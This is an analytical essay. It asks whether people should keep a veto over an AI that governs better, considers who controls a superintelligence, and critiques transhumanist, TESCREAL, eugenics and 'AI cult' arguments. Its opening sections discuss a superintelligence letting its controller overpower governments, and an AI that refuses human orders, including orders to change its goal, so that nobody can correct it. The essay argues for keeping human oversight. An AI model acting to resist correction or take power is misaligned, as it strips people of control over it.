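If years of fair tests showed that an AI made better public decisions than any government, by standards that people themselves accept, then overruling it would, on average, leave somebody worse off. Supporters of letting such an AI govern compare the case to driving. Once machines drive more safely than people, they argue, it is hard to justify letting people drive for the sake of their independence.

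Self-determination is a weaker reply to this than it seems, because political decisions mostly affect other people. Voters who choose a bad health policy also harm children, who had no vote. People may be entitled to risk their own lives for independence, but it is less clear that they may risk a child's. It is also not undemocratic to put some decisions out of voters' easy reach, as countries do with constitutions and independent courts. A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further, arguing that the rule of law is mainly a response to rulers nobody can fully trust. The commenter questions why a benevolent superintelligence should have to follow fixed rules, since they sometimes give bad results.

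But tests can only cover the kinds of decision that the AI has already faced, while a permanent handover covers every later one. An invented example shows what the power to reverse the handover might be worth. Let good AI government score 100, human government 50 and disastrous AI government 0. Suppose that people who keep a veto will sometimes use it foolishly, which lowers the score of good AI government by 2 points, but can also return to human government if the AI goes wrong. The veto is then worth keeping if the chance of disaster is above about 4 per cent, or about 7 per cent if the veto would restore human government only half the time. A disaster risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to more than 9 per cent over a century, which is above both thresholds.

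The answer changes for someone who thinks people would use their veto very badly. If foolish vetoes lose 20 points, the threshold for a fully reliable veto rises to about 29 per cent. The dispute depends partly on facts that nobody yet has, such as how often people would overrule a good AI and whether they would recognise a bad one in time. Better judgement is a strong reason to take an AI's advice and delegate many tasks to it, but a much weaker reason to give up the veto. If the AI is good and people can see that it is, they will seldom use the veto and will lose little by keeping it. Anyone who agrees with Carrico that people are owed a say has a further reason to keep it, whatever the score.

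The discussion so far assumes that people would hand power to the AI itself, but *By Strong Default* argues that they might really be handing it to whoever controls the AI. Suppose a government agency built the first superintelligence and the agency's director refused to give it up. Congress could pass a law and the president could send troops, but neither would succeed against a machine that could defeat the army. One commenter objected that Robert Oppenheimer did not seize power with the atomic bomb. But a superintelligence might be able to run a police force and replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every dictator has needed, which a bomb cannot do.

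*By Strong Default* considers two solutions. If AI improved slowly and many groups had it, no single group could overpower the others, but more people would have dangerous systems. Alternatively, developers could build an AI that protected democracy even against its owners. Such an AI would have to refuse some human orders, including orders to change this goal, so nobody could correct it if its designers had misunderstood what democracy requires. It would also stop people from adopting a better form of government if they found one.

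## What the movement's history and its likeness to religion can prove

People who would trust a superintelligence with permanent power can sound as if they are waiting for a god, and many critics conclude that transhumanism is a religion in disguise. Others trace it to early twentieth-century eugenics. Both groups use a belief's origins to judge whether anyone should hold it. Such arguments can work, but they need more premises than critics usually supply.

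### When an origin counts against a belief

The German chemist August Kekulé said he had thought of the ring structure of benzene after dozing by the fire and seeing a snake seize its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but nobody rejects the structure on that account, because chemists later tested it. A debunking argument therefore needs more than an embarrassing origin:

1. People came to hold a belief through some process.
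2. That process would have led them to the belief whether or not it was true.
3. They have no good evidence for it from anywhere else.
4. So they are not justified in holding it.

A successful argument of this kind debunks the movement's testimony, but it does not show that the belief is false. An outsider is left with whatever the other evidence supports. Suppose an outsider gives a great upheaval a 20 per cent chance of coming, and then meets a member of a movement who expects it. If 90 per cent of members would expect an upheaval whether or not one was coming, the chance stays at 20 per cent. If 90 per cent would expect one when it was coming but only 30 per cent when it was not, the chance rises to about 43 per cent.

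Critics of AI safety often leave out the third premise. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the ideologies behind research on aligning AI undermine its "moral and intellectual legitimacy". Others suggest that wealthy people dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone. This may well explain why donors fund one kind of research and neglect another, and it is fair to criticize those priorities. But the motive doesn't show that the risk is imaginary, since rich people might worry about pandemics, which are real, for the same reason.

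How much a belief's origin matters also depends on whether the belief can be tested. People can now measure how well machines do AI research, so it makes little difference who first hoped or feared that machines would do it. Origin matters more for a belief that no measurement can settle, such as the belief that intelligence matters more than kindness. Someone who learns that they value intelligence only because their friends do has a reason to reconsider, but so does someone who values kindness only because their friends do.

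### How far the likeness to religion goes

Transhumanist hopes are old. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) starts with Gilgamesh, the legendary king who sought immortality, then turns to Paul's promise that the dead will rise "in the twinkling of an eye" and a Buddhist text in which people will live for 80,000 years. Transhumanists expect the singularity to be a similar break in history and hope to become immortal through medicine or uploading. Many also think a superintelligence will have the power to save or destroy everyone.

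Some parallels are closer than that. According to Hughes, most people who expect a singularity also expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence, much as some Christians expect to rise to heaven while others stay behind. Moravec compared present-day humans to a spent rocket stage and wrote that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten". The Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomes the comparison with religion and matches the singularity with the Millennium of Mormon prophecy. Kurzweil put a joke picture of himself as a street prophet in one of his books.

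The historian of religion Catherine Wessinger, quoted by PBS, says millennialists expect collective rather than individual salvation. By this definition, a transhumanist who expects technology to free all humanity from ageing is a millennialist. A socialist who expects a revolution to free all humanity from poverty is one too, so the definition covers much besides religion.

Hughes reports that most believers in the singularity angrily reject the comparison. He quotes a list of differences that one of them presumably added to Wikipedia: their expectations rest on evidence, the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. In *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, Messerly (2018) similarly distinguishes the two, granting that transhumanists want some of what religious believers want but saying they seek it through science and technology. This difference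 matters because doctors can test a drug against ageing and cannot test a promise of heaven. However, a description of how transhumanists mean to reason is not evidence that they reason that way.

People's responses to failed predictions are more informative. In 1844 the followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return. When he did not, some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group. Yudkowsky, by contrast, disowned his forecast that a singularity would come in 2021 and went from hoping for superintelligence to warning against it. Kurzweil has kept his dates and graded his own predictions generously. Some members of the movement therefore respond to evidence much better than others, which is a reason to judge them individually.

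Surveys also provide good evidence that people expect the end of the world without much reason. Hughes cites a 2012 survey in 21 countries in which 14 per cent of respondents thought the world would end in their lifetimes, and a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050. Research on AI cannot have produced most of these beliefs. So a feeling that history is about to end deserves little weight by itself, and this applies to LessWrong readers as well as religious believers.

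But transhumanism's opponents show the same readiness. The retired minister Tom Horn believes Satan will use enhancement technology to create "nephilim", hybrids of humans and demonic angels. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people in a campaign against scientists whose work he thought threatened human nature. Neither man discredits Sandel or Habermas, who reached their objections to enhancement by argument. Hughes also finds utopian and occult ideas among nineteenth-century Americans who campaigned against slavery and for women's right to vote, but slavery was wrong whatever else its opponents believed.

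### New theologies within transhumanism

The second contradiction Hughes found in the movement is that atheists who trust in intelligence end up with theologies of their own. Hughes reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 93 per cent of respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Two thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, about a quarter described themselves as religious or spiritual in some way, and about 1 per cent gave transhumanism as their religion. Members therefore did not generally see transhumanism as a religion, but they could be wrong about whether their beliefs resemble one.

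Some transhumanists reached conclusions about gods and resurrection from premises about physics and computers. The physicist Frank Tipler assumed that the universe would eventually collapse, and that the collapse would allow computation that felt endless to those inside it. He argued that future beings could then "resurrect" every creature that had ever lived by simulating it. Astronomers have since found that the universe will probably keep expanding, so the collapse his argument requires is unlikely to happen.

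Bostrom's simulation argument compares the number of simulated histories with the number of real ones. If advanced civilisations ran, for example, 999 detailed simulations of people like us for each real history, somebody who could not tell which kind of history they were in should put the chance that theirs was simulated at 99.9 per cent. Hughes presents the argument as showing that we probably live in a simulation. Bostrom's 2003 paper is more cautious, and leaves open the possibility that almost no civilisations reach this ability, or that almost none of those that do choose to use it. Any simulators would be finite beings subject to the laws of their own world, but they could watch us, work miracles and give us an afterlife. Hughes therefore calls them a kind of naturalistic God.

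The Order of Cosmic Engineers went further, expecting that natural beings very like the gods of religion would one day exist. Its members hoped to help bring them about by spreading benign intelligence through the universe. They also said that such beings might already exist, and might even have designed our universe for life.

Hughes does not think any of this betrays the Enlightenment, because the reasoning starts from nature, not revelation. He is right about that, but natural premises can still be false or untested. Later astronomical evidence contradicted Tipler's. Bostrom's argument assumes that computers can host conscious minds, which nobody has shown. No evidence supports the Order's suggestion that gods may already exist. These problems with the premises would remain even if the conclusions did not resemble religion.

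### Four questions to ask of a forecast

Hughes (2008) thinks the history of religion can still help people judge forecasts. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, he argues that thinking about the future of the whole species introduces deeper biases than thinking about handguns or nuclear power does. He names four: certainty that utopia will come, certainty that catastrophe will come, fatalism about what people can do, and messianic faith in particular people or acts.

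In a later essay, Hughes found the first bias in Kurzweil, together with fatalism. He found fatalism joined to certainty of catastrophe in the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who was sure that AI would cause "mega-deaths". He saw messianic thinking among some followers of the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky had founded, because they believed that certain activities there would prevent the apocalypse and ensure utopia. Each bias suggests a question for anyone who makes a forecast about AI:

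- Utopian certainty: what could go wrong, and how likely is it?
- Apocalyptic certainty: which outcomes would people survive, and what evidence would make them more likely?
- Fatalism: what could people do now that would change the result?
- Messianism: does everything depend on one person, company or act, and what shows that it would work?

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, summarises a hopeful forecast and a fearful one. In the hopeful one, the investor Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will be the most beneficial invention in human history, and he says that people who push for delay are to blame for the deaths of those it could have saved. This does badly on the first question, because the accusation holds only if AI would save those people without killing as many others. Andreessen therefore needs an estimate of the risk as well as of the benefits. He is not a fatalist, though, since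 people can be guilty of causing a delay only if delay is possible. He doesn't place his hopes in one person either, but he does expect a great deal of one technology. Hunger is a hard case for it, since Brennan notes that famine now happens only where governments are very badly run.

Yudkowsky makes the fearful forecast. He believes that with our present understanding nobody can program an artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do most of what people can) that won't wipe out humanity, so he wants research to stop. He is not a fatalist either, since he thinks a halt or a better understanding would change the outcome. The charge of messianism fits him less well than it did in 2008, because he now looks to a treaty between governments rather than to one small institute. He is more open to criticism for his certainty. The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone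 Dies*, leaves no room for a superintelligence that does great harm but that people survive. The title is not itself an argument, but it gives readers reason to check whether the book's argument rules out that outcome.

A forecast can fail all these tests and still be right. If an astronomer found an asteroid that would hit the Earth next month, and only one rocket could reach it, she would be certain of disaster and would put all her hope in a single crew. Her calculations would justify both. A forecast that AI will make offices 2 per cent more productive would pass the tests easily but could be badly wrong. The tests help to show where a forecaster should provide evidence.

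### The TESCREAL argument

The most influential attempt to use transhumanism's history against AI development is a 2024 paper by Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related ideologies: extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a singularity), modern cosmism (the desire for intelligence to spread through the universe and re-engineer it), rationalism (meaning the rationalist community), effective altruism (the attempt to use evidence to do the most good possible), and longtermism.

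Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's claims. According to the paper, the seven ideologies share roots in eugenics and many of the same members. Their followers look forward to a utopia, fear an apocalypse, and have kept the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists. On this account, the ideologies also receive a great deal of money from technology billionaires and together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence.

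There is good evidence that these movements share people. At Truthdig's online event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres used Bostrom as an example. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he worked closely with Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. Torres said that listing all these connections for every person they discussed was making the paper unmanageable, so they invented the acronym.

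There is also good evidence of shared funding. Peter Thiel, who Hughes says was the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute, also funded anti-ageing research and plans for floating cities. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. Much of this came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, who was buying shares in the company rather than donating.

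However, one man's connections do not show that the seven movements are one. Some transhumanists can be longtermists, and some longtermists effective altruists, without any effective altruist being a transhumanist. Selecting the people with the most connections also overstates the overlap among ordinary members. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh call the acronym a conspiracy theory that joins groups with incompatible beliefs, an objection they were still discussing on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes experienced these divisions first-hand in the World Transhumanist Association, where his surveys found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. But he reports that in 2009 libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to take over its board and pushed out the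 left. This supports his point that the groups are opposed, but his claim that Thiel's money then helped the winners dominate the movement also supports part of the case against them.

Brennan gives the fairest account of what the acronym gets right. A medieval peasant who heard American Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that they agree on a lot, such as voting and equal laws. Similarly, Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know they share these assumptions will find their argument hard to follow. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting posthumans.

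Torres answers that the two camps want nearly the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone. But that disagreement decides what they want governments to do. A person who puts the risk at 1 per cent may want to build AI faster, and one who puts it at 90 per cent will want to stop, even if both want the same future in space. So the acronym is useful for explaining the assumptions they share, but not for predicting what they will support.

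### Descent from eugenics

Gebru said that working on the paper persuaded her that the link between general AI and eugenics was direct. The case for this link begins with Julian Huxley. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, says that he developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. His essay on transhumanism had already appeared in 1957, so the dates do not quite fit. Even so, *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023) quotes a historical account that lists him, with the geneticists Hermann Muller and J. B. S. Haldane, among those who "continued to argue the case for eugenics into the 1960s".

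Huxley's influence on today's transhumanists is less certain, since More says the modern movement chose its name without knowing that Huxley had used it. Hughes thinks Haldane was a more immediate forerunner, and credits him with rejecting the pseudoscience and authoritarianism of eugenics in favour of letting people choose their own genetic traits. If Haldane was still arguing for eugenics in the 1960s, he cannot have broken with it as completely as Hughes suggests. So the critics are right that the movement has eugenicists among its ancestors, even if Huxley was not the main influence.

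The force of the eugenics charge depends on what "eugenics" means. Torres distinguishes a first wave, whose supporters tried to change the population over many generations by influencing who had children, from a second wave, whose supporters hope to alter people directly with new technology. Many scholars call the second wave "liberal eugenics" because individuals would choose for themselves. The first wave led governments to sterilise people by force, which is the main reason the word is now a term of abuse. Nearly all living transhumanists oppose eugenics if the word means forcing people, as Hughes points out. If it means any attempt to give children better traits, it includes screening embryos for a fatal disease, which many people accept. A critic who uses the wide meaning to call transhumanism eugenics and the narrow one to condemn it is equivocating.

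Torres also argues that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That could be true, given the pressure to keep up with people who are enhanced. But this is a prediction about how enhancement would work, and it would be just as worrying if the movement had no historical connection to Huxley.

The evidence about the movement's recent attitudes is more damaging than its ancestry. Globaia's guide lists several of the paper's examples. In 1996 leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others, though he added that IQ scores had been rising. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a scoring system that deducted points from people with an IQ of 100 and could add points only for those above 120. People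 working on AI scored highest, and people working on poverty or climate change scored low.

These examples show that some influential people measured human worth, or at least usefulness, in ways that earlier eugenicists would have recognised. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres call such attitudes "pervasive". But Torres set out to collect "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", and the worst cases cannot show how common the attitudes are. The examples give a reason to distrust these people's judgement about who should benefit from AI, but they are not evidence about whether a machine can improve itself, or whether it would be dangerous.

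*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the critics' historical method to the critics themselves, arguing that their language about millenarianism comes from theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Someone could also attribute Torres's criticism to a personal break with longtermism, a movement Torres once belonged to. Neither point answers Gebru and Torres's arguments, and critics should be equally careful about dismissing a forecast because Huxley was a eugenicist.

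### Whether these beliefs drive the race

The paper's largest claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, even though many people working on it do not hold them. The case is strongest for the early years. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", co-edited the first book about it, and said he aimed to build a "transhuman AGI". Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a Singularity Summit in 2010. Few people then expected to make money from general AI. Gebru recalls that researchers in her field used to laugh when Elon Musk talked about its dangers.

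But scientists wanted to build thinking machines long before anyone called themselves an Extropian. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a summer of research on the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru says scholars have found eugenic undertones in the work of AI's founders too. If so, those attitudes could have reached the field without passing through transhumanism, and the acronym would explain less than the paper claims.

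Today profit is enough to motivate many companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that present general AI as the next stage of human history, and argues that they disguise commercial and technical decisions made by particular companies and investors. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that AI executives express something like faith, including a belief that technology solves problems better than anything else. Both can be true, since an executive can believe in a technology and also expect to get rich from it. Chinese companies are only months behind the American leaders, and Extropian influence isn't needed to explain why they compete.

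It is plausible that transhumanist beliefs helped start the race and that money and rivalry between states now keep it going. If that is right, persuading every transhumanist to give up those beliefs would hardly slow it. To learn how much the beliefs still matter, researchers would have to ask people at AI companies what they believe and whether they would do the same work for the same pay without those beliefs. Hughes surveyed members of a transhumanist association, not people who build AI, so his results can't settle this. The more than 1,100 employees who signed the letter on pacing AI in July 2026 showed that they were worried, but they could sign it without holding any view about posthumans.

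Some of the paper's better arguments do not depend on this history. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can test a system built for one purpose, but cannot design adequate tests for one meant to do everything. Testers can look for particular dangers in a general system, but they can't foresee every use people will find for it. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, and engineers would face it even if they had never heard of transhumanism. Gebru and Torres also say that companies collect more training data than anyone can document, and talk about far-off extinction while avoiding responsibility for harm they are doing now.

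### The charge that AI has become a cult

*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) brought the religious comparison into the policy debate in September. Maréchal describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect all-knowing machines, plan to upload themselves and look forward to posthumans replacing our species. She thinks they have too much power to ignore. SpaceX, which went public in June, told investors that the industry was close to building such machines, and Musk was still worth more than $900 billion.

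The word "cult" usually suggests that a group controls its members as well as holding strange beliefs. A few small groups around the rationalist community have harmed their members in this way, and Asterisk's *Rat Traps* describes some of them. Maréchal's evidence is about beliefs, wealth and political influence, and it does not show that AI companies control their staff like this. Their employees move between rivals and sometimes criticise them in public. It is more accurate, and still worrying, to say that a few very rich people hold unusual beliefs and have the means to act on them.

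Several of these critics also assume that AI is much less capable than it now is. Maréchal calls the promise of general AI "speculative hype". Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, calls the quest for it "hallucinatory". Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that speculation about AI is full of unfounded claims, and that Bostrom never explained how a superintelligence would come about. These criticisms are much less plausible now that machines prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts do. Grba is also mistaken about Bostrom, who described how a machine might improve itself, though his account has serious gaps.

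This progress does not support everything Maréchal attributes to the believers. An AI that proves theorems is not all-knowing, and its proofs are not evidence that it is conscious or that minds can be uploaded. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" within five years. That forecast is easier to take seriously than it would have been in 2020, but its deadline is 2031, and there is no agreed way to measure humanity's collective intelligence.

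Other complaints don't depend on how capable AI becomes. Maréchal says that Musk's products generated sexualised images of women and children without their consent, and that this was wrong whether or not general AI is near. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that people who promise to save humanity often picture a humanity that leaves out Black and other marginalised people. Researchers can check this directly by looking at whom AI systems harm and who has a say in building them.

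Maréchal's most serious charge is that the industry ultimately aims to automate away human labour and autonomy, and to replace democracy with rule by a few rich men over a permanent underclass. This charge depends on AI succeeding, because a company whose machines did not work could still waste money and mistreat people, but it could not make most workers unnecessary.
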